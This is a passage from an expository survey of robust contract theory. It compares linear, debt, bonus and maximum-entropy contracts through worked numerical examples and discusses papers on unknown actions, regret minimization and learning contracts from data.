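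Gutiérrez and Salas-Fumás also say that live-or-die contracts may achieve the full surplus when the likelihood ratio does not rise. In the exponential example, the ratio rises, but a live-or-die contract still achieves almost all of the surplus.

The proposition becomes true if we add double monotonicity, but it is then a special case of Innes's result. Maximum entropy gives a reason to expect a rising likelihood ratio, which Innes assumes.

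### Limits on how bad unknown actions can be

However, part of the restriction can follow from the principal's ignorance if she judges contracts by their worst case. In *Contracting with Unknown Technologies*, Antić (2021) studies an investor who knows one technology that the entrepreneur has, where a technology specifies an outcome distribution for each level of effort. The entrepreneur may have others, but the investor knows a limit on how bad their outcome distributions can be. This limit distinguishes the model from Carroll's. Antić looks for the best contract for the entrepreneur among those that guarantee the investor a required return.

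In his example, profit is 0, 1/2 or 1. With the known technology, an effort of e between 0 and 1 yields a profit of 1/2 with probability 2e/3 and a profit of 1 with probability e²/3. It costs the entrepreneur e²/2. The investor requires an expected return of 1/48. The best contract depends on what else the entrepreneur might be able to do:

| Other technologies the investor allows for | Her claim if profit is 1/2 | Her claim if profit is 1 | Effort | Entrepreneur's payoff |
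|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.033 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.145 |
| Those that yield zero profit at most five times in six | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.60 | 0.075 |
| Any | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.0625 |

Effort and payoffs in the table assume that he turns out to have only the known technology.

The first contract is a live-or-die contract, which is unsafe for the investor if other technologies are possible. The entrepreneur might have one that produces a profit of 1 more often, and she would then more often get nothing. In the worst case, he never produces the profit of 1/2, on which she has the larger claim. Reducing that claim to match her claim on a profit of 1 therefore costs her nothing in the worst case and makes the entrepreneur better off. By this reasoning, her claim should never fall as profit rises. Antić derives this condition, which is one half of double monotonicity, without mentioning fraud.

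The second contract is debt of 1/8. The lower bound ensures that profit is positive with probability at least 1/6, so the debt guarantees the investor 1/6 × 1/8 = 1/48. A larger claim on a profit of 1 would weaken the entrepreneur's incentive without raising the investor's guarantee, because in the worst case the entrepreneur would produce only a profit of 0 or 1/2.

If any technology is possible, the same debt guarantees the investor only about half of what she requires. The entrepreneur might have a technology that takes no effort and yields a profit of 1 about 8.6 percent of the time and nothing otherwise, and he would like it as much as the known one. The investor then needs a linear contract, as in Carroll's model, that gives her a 25 percent share.

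Antić finds the same pattern more generally. The best contract approaches debt as the lower bound approaches the known technology, and it is linear when there is no bound. Between these extremes, for some sets of technologies, it can combine the two, giving the investor a fixed claim first and then a share of the rest.

### An agent who can keep searching

In Carroll's model, the agent takes a single action. *Robust Contracting for Sequential Search* (Durandard, Vaidya and Xu, 2025) lets him try projects one after another, like an inventor who tests several designs. Each project costs him something to try and yields a random prize. He can stop at any time and then gives the principal one of the prizes he has found. She knows one of his projects and wants the contract that guarantees her the most, whatever other projects he may have. A debt contract achieves this and does strictly better than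 any linear contract if the known project is costly.

The explanation uses a result on search by Martin Weitzman from 1979. The index of a project is the number r that solves

c = E[max(y − r, 0)],

where c is the cost of trying the project and y is its prize. If someone who keeps the entire prize already has one worth r, he is indifferent between stopping and trying the project. Suppose the known project costs 1 and yields 10 or 0 with equal probability, like high effort in case (a) of the standing example. Its index is then 8, because 0.5 × (10 − 8) = 1.

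Suppose the principal takes the first 8 of any prize and the agent keeps the rest. If the agent has only the known project, he gets 2 half the time, which just covers his cost, and she expects 4, the whole surplus. He may also have a project she doesn't know about. If it yields a prize of 8 or less, he earns nothing from it, so he has as much reason as before to try the known project. If it yields more than 8, he may stop, but she then gets 8. Her guarantee is therefore still 4. No contract could guarantee her more, since the known project may be the only one he has.

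With a linear contract, the agent stops too early. At a 40 percent share, the known project is no longer worth trying once he has a prize of more than 5. If an unknown project gives him slightly more than 5 for free, he stops and takes his 40 percent, and the principal gets only about 3. A smaller share makes him stop at even lower prizes, while a larger one leaves the principal less than 3 if he has only the known project. The best linear guarantee is therefore 3.

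In Carroll's model, the same debt contract would guarantee the principal nothing, because the agent would prefer a free action that produces an outcome of 10 one time in a thousand. In the search model, the agent can try that project first and still go on to the known one if it fails. Letting the agent try any two of his projects in sequence is enough by itself to replace the linear contract with debt.

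Durandard and colleagues show that every contract with the largest guarantee pays the agent nothing unless the prize exceeds some minimum. If the agent can try the same project repeatedly, pure debt is the only contract with that guarantee. If the principal must also have an incentive to contribute, debt combined with a share of the remainder is best. A cap on the agent's earnings is appropriate if the agent is risk-averse.

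However, the principal must know more than the project's cost and average prize to set the debt. If the known project always yielded 5, its index would be 4, and an agent who had to hand over the first 8 would never try it.

### Learning from an earlier agent

Carroll's principal never learns anything about the agent's unknown actions, which is another reason to doubt that linear contracts are always best in his setting. In *Robust Contracts with Exploration* (Liu 2022), the principal hires two agents in succession and observes the first agent's action, including its cost and outcome distribution, before offering the second a new contract. A nonlinear first contract might be worthwhile if it revealed more about what agents can do.

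What the principal learns depends on how the two agents' sets of actions are related. If the sets are unrelated, she learns nothing and offers Carroll's linear contract twice. If the second agent has all of the first agent's actions and possibly others, the principal adds the action she observed to those she already knew, and linear contracts are best in both periods.

If both agents have the same actions, she also learns from what the first agent didn't do. Suppose she offers a 44.7 percent share in the standing example and he chooses high effort. Then neither agent can have an action worth more than 1.24 to him at that share. If she offers the second agent the same contract, she can expect 55.3 percent of 5, or about 2.76, instead of the 1.53 she could guarantee at the start.

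With this extra knowledge, a nonlinear second contract can be best, but only if the first contract was nonlinear. Liu shows that the principal maximizes her total guarantee by starting with a linear contract, after which the best second contract is also linear. If she knows several actions at the start, his proof for identical sets of actions also requires a condition on marginal costs. Carroll's result therefore holds up better under this kind of learning than under sequential search.

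### Known costs and the active-systems school

The Russian theory of active systems reaches a different conclusion about linear pay. In its basic model, as *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* describes it, the principal sees the agent's action and knows what each action costs him. She chooses the action with the largest surplus, pays him exactly its cost if he takes it, and pays nothing for any other action. If she cannot rely on him to choose that action when he is indifferent, she adds a tiny bonus.

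In the earlier example with effort costs of a²/2, the principal would pay 0.5 for an effort of 1 and earn 0.5. The best proportional scheme would earn her only 0.25, because it pays the same rate for every unit of effort, although the first units cost the agent much less than the last.

The school has also studied hidden actions. In the survey, Dmitry Novikov reports a result from his 1998 book that assumes risk-neutral parties, a bounded penalty and a strictly rising likelihood ratio. For any payment scheme, there is a step scheme that does at least as well, paying a fixed amount once the outcome reaches some level. This resembles Innes's result without double monotonicity. The same reasoning leads to a step if the most the principal can pay is a fixed sum instead of the whole outcome.

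The book also covers cases in which the principal knows only a range for some parameter and judges schemes by their worst case. Cost-compensating and step-type schemes are still optimal in these cases, and proportional schemes never do better. Whether a worst-case criterion leads to linear contracts therefore also depends on what the principal considers possible.

In the active-systems models, the principal may be unsure about the agent's parameters or outside conditions, but she knows which actions he can choose. Carroll's principal does not know all the available actions and cannot see which one the agent takes. Her guarantee depends on the agent's assured payoff, which is zero under a scheme that only covers his costs. This does little harm when the principal sees the action, because she pays only for the one she asked for, but when she sees only the outcome, her guarantee disappears,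 as it does with the debt contract in Carroll's model.

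## How do maximum entropy and minimax compare on the same problem?

Maximum entropy is also a worst-case rule, but it guards against a forecaster's losses, which differ from a principal's. In the running example, the maximum-entropy contract earns the principal slightly more than the best linear contract if the forecast is right, but far less if the forecast is wrong and the agent knows it.

### The worst case for a forecaster

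*Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) describes a game in which a forecaster announces a probability q(x) for every outcome x. If x occurs, he loses −ln q(x), so he loses a lot if he called x unlikely. He knows only that the true distribution belongs to some set, such as all distributions with a given average. The forecast with the smallest worst-case expected loss is the maximum-entropy distribution in that set.

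For a known average a, the proof has two steps. First, the maximum-entropy probabilities have the form exp(−A − Bx), so the logarithmic loss at outcome x is A + Bx, and its expected value is A + Ba under every distribution with that average. Second, any other forecast has a higher expected loss than A + Ba if the maximum-entropy distribution is true, because expected logarithmic loss is lowest when the forecast matches the true probabilities. The other forecast's worst-case expected loss is therefore also higher than A + Ba.

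In the standing example, low effort yields 1 on average. The maximum-entropy forecast gives the outcomes 0, 5 and 10 probabilities of 0.826, 0.147 and 0.026, and its expected loss is 0.54 for every true distribution with that average. A forecast of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05 has the same average, but its expected loss is 0.45 if low effort never yields 5 and 0.59 if low effort never yields 10.

The proof resembles the one for linear contracts in the known-means model. The forecast's expected loss and the contract's expected profit are each the same under every distribution that fits the averages. The maximum-entropy forecast is the best reply to the maximum-entropy distribution, and the best linear contract is a best reply to the distribution with only the two extreme outcomes. The two methods protect against different distributions because they use different losses.

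Grünwald and Dawid extend the result to other losses. They define the generalized entropy of a distribution as the smallest expected loss that someone who knew the distribution could achieve. Logarithmic loss gives Shannon entropy, and other losses give other entropies. Under fairly broad conditions, the distribution with the largest generalized entropy is the least favourable one, and the best reply to it includes a minimax decision. In the standing example, three losses lead to three different answers:

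| Forecaster's loss | Generalized entropy | Low effort: probabilities of 0, 5, 10 | High effort: probabilities of 0, 5, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | −Σ p ln p | 0.826, 0.147, 0.026 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Brier score (squared errors in the announced probabilities) | 1 − Σ p² | 0.80, 0.20, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Squared error of a single guess at the outcome | Variance | 0.90, 0, 0.10 | 0.50, 0, 0.50 |

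The last row is case (a), the least favourable distribution in the known-means model. Like the principal, someone who has to guess a number fears extreme outcomes.

Gutiérrez and Salas-Fumás use the game to connect maximum entropy with cautious decision-making, and say the conclusion is robust to other loss functions. This is only partly true. Each loss has an entropy whose maximum leads to the cautious decision, but that entropy is usually not Shannon's. Giordano's account is more accurate. His players choose their beliefs as cautious forecasters in a fictitious prediction problem, then use those beliefs in a game with different payoffs.

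### The worst case for a principal

A principal's loss is the negative of her profit, so the generalized entropy of a pair of distributions, one for low effort and one for high, is highest where a fully informed principal would earn least. This happens in case (a), where she would earn 3.75, compared with 3.91 under the maximum-entropy distributions and 4 in case (b).

Grünwald and Dawid also assume that the decision-maker's choice does not affect nature. In her problem it does, because the outcome depends on the agent's action, which he chooses after reading the contract. *The Maximum von Neumann Entropy Principle* (Wu and Farnia, 2026) extends the theory to matrices used in quantum physics and machine learning, and gives a version of the theorem with simple conditions. The loss must be affine in the unknown state, convex in the decision, and continuous in both.

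The principal's profit satisfies none of these conditions, because it jumps when the agent switches from one action to another. *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts* (Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong, 2026) points out that the agent's response can make the principal's expected profit discontinuous in the payments. In case (a), for instance, cutting the bonus for an outcome of 10 from 2.50 to 2.49 reduces her profit from 3.75 to 0.75.

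The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the known-means model, the best linear contract and the two-outcome distribution are still best replies to each other. In Carroll's unknown-actions model, such a pair generally doesn't exist unless the principal can randomize.

Maximum entropy does better when nobody reacts to the decision. In the newsvendor problem, a retailer orders stock before knowing demand. *Regret in the Newsvendor Model with Partial Information* finds that maximum-entropy distributions perform well in this problem when the retailer wants to keep the largest regret small. Suppose demand is 0, 5 or 10 with an average of 5, and each unit costs half its selling price. Maximum entropy recommends ordering 5 units, which is the best order under every distribution with that average. The recommendation can be wrong at other prices, but the retailer's order doesn't change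 what customers want.

### The standing example under both methods

Under the maximum-entropy distributions, the likelihood ratios of the outcomes 0, 5 and 10 are 0.40, 2.26 and 12.7. The principal therefore pays only for an outcome of 10. For the agent to choose high effort, the payment t must satisfy (0.333 − 0.026)t ≥ 1, so she sets t to the minimum, 3.26. Her expected payment is 1.09 and her expected profit is 3.91.

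Suppose the agent knows the true distributions and the principal doesn't. Let h be the probability that high effort yields 5, and q the probability that low effort does. Given the known averages, h and q determine the other probabilities. The agent chooses high effort under the contract only if h − q is at most 0.186, and the maximum-entropy distributions put h − q exactly at that limit. If high effort yields 5 more often than the principal assumed, and low effort yields 5 no more often than she assumed, the agent no longer finds high effort worthwhile, because it yields 10 less often.

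In case (b), the agent chooses low effort however large the bonus is. The principal's profit is 1 − 0.33 = 0.67, less than the 1 she would earn by paying nothing.

This failure also occurs in less extreme cases. If we treat all combinations of h between 0 and 1 and q between 0 and 0.2 as equally likely, the agent chooses high effort in only 29 percent of them, and the maximum-entropy contract earns 1.63 on average. The equal weights are arbitrary, but the result suggests that the contract leaves little room for error.

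The table below compares four contracts. It assumes that the agent knows the true distributions and that the principal knows only the averages, except in the second column. The last column also allows for actions the principal doesn't know about.

| Contract | Profit if the maximum-entropy distributions are true | Guarantee | Largest regret | Guarantee with unknown actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
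| No payment | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3.26 for an outcome of 10 | 3.91 | 0.67 | 3.33 | 0 |
| 25 percent share | 3.75 | 3.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 44.7 percent share | 2.76 | 2.76 | 1.24 | 1.53 |

The 25 percent share earns her 0.16 less than the maximum-entropy contract if that contract's forecast is right, and can earn her 3.08 more if the forecast is wrong. To protect herself against unknown actions, she would need the 44.7 percent share, but if there are no such actions, she earns 2.76 with it instead of 3.75.

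The example is unfavorable to maximum entropy because the agent is risk-neutral, so the contract puts the whole payment on one outcome. For an agent with logarithmic utility and continuous effort, the maximum-entropy contract is itself affine in output.

### From two outcomes to many

If the only possible outcomes are 0 and 10, the two methods agree because the averages determine the probabilities. Both lead to the contract for case (a), which is then the same as the 25 percent share.

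Adding the outcome 5 raises the maximum-entropy bonus from 2.5 to 3.26. If the outcome can instead be any whole number from 0 to 10, the maximum-entropy distribution for high effort gives each outcome probability 1/11, while low effort yields 10 only about once in 2,000 periods. An outcome of 10 is therefore excellent evidence of high effort, so the contract pays 11.06 for it, more than the outcome is worth, and nothing for any other outcome.

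The principal expects to earn 3.99 from this contract. If high effort actually yields 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, as in case (a), she pays 5.53 on average and loses 0.53. A finer scale makes the maximum-entropy forecast look more informative, even though she has learned nothing new about either kind of effort. The 25 percent share still earns her 3.75.

### Minimizing regret

A principal might reject the worst-case criterion as too pessimistic and minimize her largest regret instead. In the running example, she would choose the same 25 percent share.

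Any contract that gets the agent to choose high effort under every distribution that fits the averages must do so in both cases. In case (a), high effort raises the probability of 10 from 0.1 to 0.5, so the payment for 10 must exceed the payment for 0 by at least 1/0.4 = 2.5 to cover the effort cost of 1. In case (b), high effort always yields 5, while low effort yields 10 with probability 0.1. The payment for 5 must therefore cover the effort cost plus the expected pay from low effort, which is at least 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25. The contract thus pays at least 1.25 for 5 and 2.5 for 10, so it never pays less than the 25 percent share.

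Under any other contract, the agent chooses low effort in at least one case. The principal then earns at most 1 when an informed principal could have earned at least 3.75, so her regret is at least 2.75. The share's largest regret is 0.25, which occurs in case (b), among others.

Minimizing regret leads to another kind of contract when the agent's cost is unknown. *Regret-Minimizing Contracts* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Marchesi, 2024) studies a principal who knows every outcome distribution but only a set of possible costs. Suppose she knows that case (b) is true but the cost of high effort might be 1.01 instead of 1. If it is 1.01, a payment of 1 for an outcome of 5 would not cover it, and her profit would drop from 4 to 1.

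Bernasconi and colleagues protect the principal by adding a small share of her own profit to each payment. If she adds 1 percent, she pays 1.04 for an outcome of 5 and 0.10 for an outcome of 10. Even at the higher cost, the agent then nets 0.03 from high effort, compared with 0.01 from low effort, so the agent chooses high effort and the principal earns 3.96.

Outcomes are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and δ is the largest possible difference in the cost of any action. If the agent receives an extra share α of the principal's profit, an error of δ in his costs can lead him to an action that is worse for her by at most about 2δ/α. The extra share costs her at most α. She balances these two losses by choosing α close to √(2δ), so her regret grows only with the square root of δ.

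Menus and random draws can lower regret further in particular problems, but they cannot improve on this square-root rate in the worst case. A purely linear contract does not achieve this rate because it ignores what she knows about the distributions. The contract that does achieve it still uses that knowledge, with the share of profit as a small correction. Finding the exact contract with the smallest regret is computationally hard, so Bernasconi and colleagues also give methods for approximating it.

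### The agent's beliefs

The maximum-entropy contract fails in case (b) because the agent knows more than the principal. If he shared her maximum-entropy beliefs, he would choose high effort whatever the true probabilities are. Her profit would then be 5 − 3.26p, where p is the true probability that high effort yields 10. It would range from 3.37 when p is 0.5 to 5 when p is 0.

The principal's profit of 5 exceeds the total surplus of 4, and the agent pays the difference. In case (b), he bears a cost of 1 for a bonus that high effort can never earn. Shared ignorance protects the principal's incentives, but it exposes the agent to losses he hasn't knowingly accepted. That ignorance is also unlikely to last if he does the job repeatedly and sees that high effort never earns the bonus.

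Even a principal who is certain that the agent holds maximum-entropy beliefs can't guarantee herself an expected profit above 3.75. Each unit of pay for the outcome 5 raises the agent's incentive by 0.186, and each unit for the outcome 10 raises it by 0.307. If she paid less than 1.25 for 5 and less than 2.5 for 10, his total incentive would be below 0.186 × 1.25 + 0.307 × 2.5 = 1, too little to cover his cost of effort. She must therefore pay at least 1.25 for 5 or at least 2.5 for 10. High effort may in truth always yield 5, or it may yield 10 half the time and 0 otherwise. In at least one of these cases her expected payment is 1.25 or more, which leaves her at most 3.75 of the expected output of 5.

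*Simple Incentives and Diverse Beliefs* (Rosenthal, 2025) looks at the opposite problem. The principal uses her own beliefs to calculate her expected profit, but she doesn't know what the agent believes. In the first part of the paper, both know the average output of each effort level, and the agent may hold any beliefs that fit those averages.

Even if the principal in the standing example correctly believes the maximum-entropy distributions, she can't rely on the contract they recommend. An agent who believes case (b) would choose low effort, and she would earn 0.91 instead of 3.91. To be sure of high effort, she needs a contract that works for an agent with any of the possible beliefs. By the argument about regret, that contract must pay at least as much as the 25 percent share for every outcome. Rosenthal proves a general version of this result for two effort levels, where the best contract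 is either linear or pays nothing.

With more effort levels, the best contract may pay nothing below a threshold and a fixed share above it. Rosenthal calls this a linear bonus contract and writes it as max(αy + β, 0), where y is output. In one of his examples, output lies between 0 and 160, and the principal believes that each effort level yields exactly its average:

| Effort | Cost to the agent | Average output | Principal's profit from a 3/8 share | Principal's profit if the agent gets everything above 80 |
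|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 40 | 25 | 40 |
| Medium | 5 | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| High | 20 | 120 | 75 | 80 |

The 3/8 share is the smallest that ensures high effort, and it guarantees her 75. The bonus contract leaves her unsure whether the agent will choose medium or high effort, but she earns 80 from either, so she only has to rule out low effort. The agent expects at least 40 in pay from high effort, or 20 after his cost. He expects at most 20 from low effort, which is what he would expect if he believed it yields 160 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise.

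That protection depends on the upper limit of output. If output could reach 250, an agent might believe that low effort yields 250 with probability 0.16. Low effort would then be worth 27.2 to him under the bonus contract, and he might prefer it to high effort. Rosenthal shows that the 3/8 share is best in this version, with a guarantee of 75.

More generally, he proves that linear contracts are best if the possible outputs extend far enough beyond the averages at both ends, so that their range is roughly four times the range of the averages. In that case, menus and randomization do not improve the principal's guarantee, although randomization often helps when actions are unknown. Linear contracts are also best in some cases where the two parties disagree about the averages.

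The proof uses a belief under which the agent responds to any contract as if it were linear. Rosenthal connects this with evidence that many people misread nonlinear price schedules in this way. A linear contract would then also have the advantage that the agent understands it.

### A penalty for implausible distributions

Maximum entropy relies on a single distribution, and the worst-case criterion treats every distribution that fits the facts as equally threatening. An intermediate approach starts from a reference distribution p₀ and also considers others, but penalizes each according to its distance from p₀. If π(x) is the principal's profit at outcome x, she evaluates a contract by the minimum over p of

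Σ p(x)π(x) + θ Σ p(x) ln[p(x)/p₀(x)].

The second sum is the relative entropy of p with respect to p₀, and θ measures her confidence in the reference. The solution is an exponential tilt of the reference,

p(x) ∝ p₀(x) exp(−π(x)/θ),

which makes unprofitable outcomes more probable. This is the multiplier approach of Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent. It usually lowers the average outcome, which makes no sense if she knows the average. Hansen (2021), in *New Formulations of Ambiguous Volatility with an Application to Optimal Dynamic Contracting*, keeps known averages fixed by adding a term to the exponent. With a known average outcome, the solution becomes

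p(x) ∝ p₀(x) exp(−π(x)/θ − λx),

where λ takes whatever value preserves the average. For a linear contract, π(x) is itself proportional to x, so λ cancels the tilt completely. The penalized profit from the 25 percent share is 3.75 for every θ.

We can apply this to the standing example by taking the maximum-entropy distributions as the reference. Suppose the agent believes them and the principal doubts only how high effort spreads its outcomes. The best contract then moves gradually from one method's answer to the other's:

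| Principal's confidence θ | Payment for 5 | Payment for 10 | Profit if the reference is true | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.25 | 2.50 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 2.73 | 3.80 | 3.63 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 2.97 | 3.85 | 3.52 |
| 3.25 or more | 0 | 3.26 | 3.91 | 3.37 |

The guarantee in the last column assumes that the agent keeps his reference beliefs. If he knows the true distributions, every contract in the table except the 25 percent share fails in case (b), where he chooses low effort and the principal earns between 0.67 and 0.73. Making the principal more cautious about the outcomes doesn't make the incentives robust to what the agent knows. The method also requires her to choose a reference and a value of θ, and her averages don't determine either one.

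Hansen uses the method for a long-term contract between an investor and the agent who runs a firm. The investor knows the firm's expected cash flow but doubts the reference model of its volatility, which may change over time. Under the best contract, the agent trusts the reference model, while the investor acts as if volatility were higher than the model implies. The parties can implement the contract with a credit line and long-term debt. The more the investor dislikes the uncertainty, the larger the credit line and the smaller the debt. The best mix of securities is substantially different when the investor doubts the expected cash flows instead, as in earlier work by Jianjun Miao and Alejandro Rivera.

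Letting θ approach zero causes more trouble when outcomes are unbounded. In Hansen's simplest example, an investor divides his wealth between a safe asset and a risky one whose returns are normally distributed with a known positive average. As θ approaches zero and his confidence vanishes, the variance he fears grows without limit, and he puts almost nothing into the risky asset. The running example avoids this problem because its outcomes lie between 0 and 10.

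*Moral Hazard under Ambiguity* (Mastrolia and Possamaï, 2018) instead puts hard limits on volatility and imposes no penalty within them. Both parties assume the worst volatility in their own range. The best contracts are linear in output and in its quadratic variation, the running total of its squared changes, so the agent's pay depends on both output's final level and how erratic it was.

If the two ranges don't overlap, the problem breaks down. Each party then considers the other's beliefs impossible, and the principal can use the contract to exploit this disagreement and bring her utility as close as she likes to its upper limit. The principal who earned 5 from a surplus of 4 benefited from a milder disagreement of the same kind.

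## How far can data replace assumptions about the distribution?

A firm that has paid people before has records of what they produced under earlier schemes. Besides providing outcome distributions, these records limit how much an agent's other actions could have been worth to him under a given scheme, because he turned them down in favor of the one he chose.

*Robust Contracts* (Antić and Georgiadis, 2022) uses this idea to look for the contract with the largest guarantee. The principal has seen the outcome distribution that a risk-neutral agent chose under each of several schemes. She doesn't know what any action costs him or what else he could do, except that he can always do nothing for free and produce zero.

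### One observed scheme

Suppose the principal in the standing example has been paying the agent 25 percent of the outcome, which has been 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, as in case (a). If she keeps paying the same share, the agent has no reason to change what he does, so her guarantee is the 3.75 she has been earning on average. In Carroll's unknown-actions model, the same share guaranteed her only 0.75, because she knew some of the agent's actions but had never seen him choose.

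Antić and Georgiadis prove that when the principal has observed only one scheme, no other contract guarantees her as much as that one. She knows only that the agent's effort costs him at most his average pay of 1.25, since otherwise he would have done nothing. If she cuts his share to 24 percent, his average pay falls to 1.20, and he stops working if his effort costs 1.22. If she offers a contract that pays more on average for the same effort, he may carry on as before, and she pays more. If she keeps the average the same but moves money between outcomes, the new payments may lead him to switch to an action she has not observed.

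Knowing an upper limit on the agent's cost helps the principal only if that limit is very low. If she knows that his effort costs at most ĉ, the best linear contract guarantees her (√5 − √ĉ)². This guarantee exceeds 3.75 only when ĉ is below 0.09, which is about 7 percent of what she has been paying him.

### Two observed schemes

With two observed schemes, a new contract is sometimes better than both. Suppose the outcome is again 0, 5 or 10, and a firm has tried a modest scheme and a generous one:

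| Scheme | Payment for 5 | Payment for 10 | Observed probabilities of 0, 5, 10 | Principal's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 2.40 |
| Generous | 4.00 | 5.12 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | 2.05 |
| New | 1.40 | 2.80 | not yet tried | at least 2.92 |

Here "ordinary effort" means the agent's choice under the modest scheme, and "extra effort" means his choice under the generous scheme. Under the modest scheme, extra effort would have raised his average pay from 0.60 to 0.90, but he didn't choose it, so it must cost him at least 0.30 more than ordinary effort. Under the generous scheme, extra effort raised his average pay by 0.336 and he chose it, so it costs him at most 0.336 more.

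The new contract pays the agent what the modest scheme did plus a tenth of the principal's profit under that scheme, which is the outcome minus the agent's pay. If an action gives the principal an average profit of π under the modest scheme, the new contract pays the agent π/10 more on average and leaves the principal 0.9π. For extra effort, π is 3.6, so the agent's average pay rises from 0.90 to 1.26.

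Suppose he responds with an action nobody has seen. That action must now be worth at least as much to him as extra effort. Under the modest scheme, it can't have been worth more than ordinary effort, which paid 0.60. Together, these two conditions give

π/10 ≥ 1.26 − 0.60 − 0.336 = 0.324.

So π is at least 3.24, and the principal earns at least 0.9 × 3.24 = 2.92.

In general, let P be the profit that extra effort would have brought under the modest scheme, and let φ be the width of the range of possible cost differences. Here P is 3.6 and φ is 0.036. The best share of profit to add is √(φ/P), and the guarantee is (√P − √φ)². This is Carroll's formula for a single known action, with φ in place of the action's cost. If the generous scheme had paid more than about 5.40 for an outcome of 10, φ would have been too large, and the principal would have done best to keep the modest scheme.

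If both observed schemes are linear, Antić and Georgiadis show that the more profitable one always has the largest guarantee of any contract. For example, suppose a 10 percent share led to an average outcome of 2 and a 25 percent share to an average of 5. The higher effort then costs the agent between 0.30 and 0.75 more. At a 20 percent share, the higher effort would pay him only 0.60 more, so he might fall back to the lower effort. A cautious principal who has tested only linear contracts therefore has no reason to try a different contract.

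With more than two schemes, the best contract is a weighted average of the observed schemes and a contract that gives the agent the whole outcome. Finding the weights is a hard optimization problem, which Antić and Georgiadis solve numerically.

They apply the method to a 2018 experiment by Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope, in which online workers had ten minutes to alternate between pressing two keys as many times as they could. Seven groups of 532 to 566 people each had a different payment scheme. The average score was 1,521 without performance pay, 2,175 at 10 cents per hundred points, and 2,188 with an 80-cent bonus for reaching 2,000 points. For all 127 combinations of these schemes, and every value of a point to the employer that they tried, no scheme guaranteed the employer more profit than the most profitable one already in the combination.

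Antić and Georgiadis suggest that this may be why firms seldom experiment with pay, and why similar firms can settle on very different schemes. But the calculation assumes all workers in a group are identical and ignores sampling error. The criterion also leaves out the value of what the principal might learn from a trial. Their own introduction mentions Safelite Autoglass, where productivity rose by 44 percent in a year after the firm replaced hourly wages with piece rates.

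### What the pseudo-dimension measures

A principal who expects to hire many agents has more reason to learn. In *The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts*, Dütting, Feldman and colleagues (2024) study a principal who must offer the same contract to a varied population of agents. She knows the type of each agent in a random sample, meaning the cost and outcome distribution of every action he could take. She can pick the contract that would have earned her the most from the sample, but it may do well there by chance and less well across the population.

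The pseudo-dimension of a class of contracts measures how flexibly the class can fit a set of agent types. The class shatters a set of types if each type can be assigned a profit target so that, for every subset of the types, some contract in the class meets the targets for exactly the types in that subset. The pseudo-dimension is the size of the largest set the class can shatter.

For example, suppose a project is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise. A self-starter succeeds half the time at no cost. A reluctant agent succeeds half the time if he makes an effort that costs him 1/4, and never otherwise. Let the targets be 0.25 for the self-starter and 0.20 for the reluctant agent. Four linear contracts produce all four possible patterns:

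| Agent's share | Profit from the self-starter | Profit from the reluctant agent | Targets met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | Self-starter only |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | Both |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.20 | Reluctant agent only |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | Neither |

Linear contracts therefore shatter this pair. A class of contracts that can shatter more types can also fit more chance patterns in a sample, so the principal needs to observe more agents.

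### How many agents the principal must observe

Dütting and colleagues scale the outcomes so that the best is worth 1. They ask how many sampled agents the principal needs to come within ε of the best profit in the class, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. With n actions and m outcomes, and leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, the answers are:

| Class | Pseudo-dimension | Agents needed |
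|---|---|---|
| Linear contracts | log n | (1/ε²) log(1/δ) |
| Bounded contracts (no payment above 1) | m log n | (1/ε²)(m + log(1/δ)) |
| Unbounded contracts | m log n | No finite number is enough |

Linear contracts need few observations because an agent changes his action at most n − 1 times as his share rises from zero to one. The principal can also round the share up to the next multiple of ε. Rounding up doesn't lower the average outcome and costs her at most ε, so the number of agents she needs no longer depends on n.

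Even for linear contracts, she can't avoid the factor 1/ε². In the example above, a 50 percent share earns her 0.25 from each person, while paying nothing earns 0.50 from each self-starter and nothing from anyone else. Paying nothing is better if more than half the population are self-starters. When the proportion is close to half, finding out whether it is above or below half is like detecting a slight bias in a coin.

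Bounded and unbounded contracts have about the same pseudo-dimension, but an unbounded contract can lose the principal any amount. For example, a payment of 1,000 for an outcome that no sampled agent produces costs nothing in the sample. But if one agent in 10,000 always produces that outcome, the payment costs the principal 0.1 per agent on average, a tenth of the value of the best outcome.

A principal who restricts herself to a simple class of contracts may miss the best one. In the earlier example with four actions, the best contract earned 3.7 times as much as the best linear one. But if we rescale the example so that the top outcome is 1 instead of 1,000, the loss from using a linear contract is only 0.0027, which is within the margin for a principal who accepts an error of 0.01.

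All these bounds assume that the principal sees agents' complete types, which the principals in the earlier models cannot do. If she sees only outcomes, the number of trials she needs may grow exponentially with the number of possible outcomes, even when all agents are the same. Dütting and colleagues take this result from work by Banghua Zhu and others, and conclude that learning who is in the population is much easier than learning what each action does.

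### When outcomes alone are enough

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Are Bounded Contracts Learnable and Approximately Optimal?*, show that for an agent whose type is fixed, two assumptions make the number of trials at most polynomial, rather than exponential, in the number of outcomes. The first is that a costlier action makes the outcome at least as likely to reach any given level. The second is that the agent's spending has diminishing returns.

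Their method uses bonuses for reaching a threshold. Suppose that spending c gives the agent a probability √c of reaching some outcome or better. With a bonus of r, he spends just enough to reach it with probability r/2. The principal sees how often he succeeds at each bonus she tries. She also knows that he spends until the marginal cost of raising his probability of success equals the bonus. By adding up these marginal costs, she can work out that succeeding with probability q costs him q², although she never sees what he spends. Without diminishing returns, the agent might never choose some actions under any threshold bonus, and the principal would learn nothing about them.

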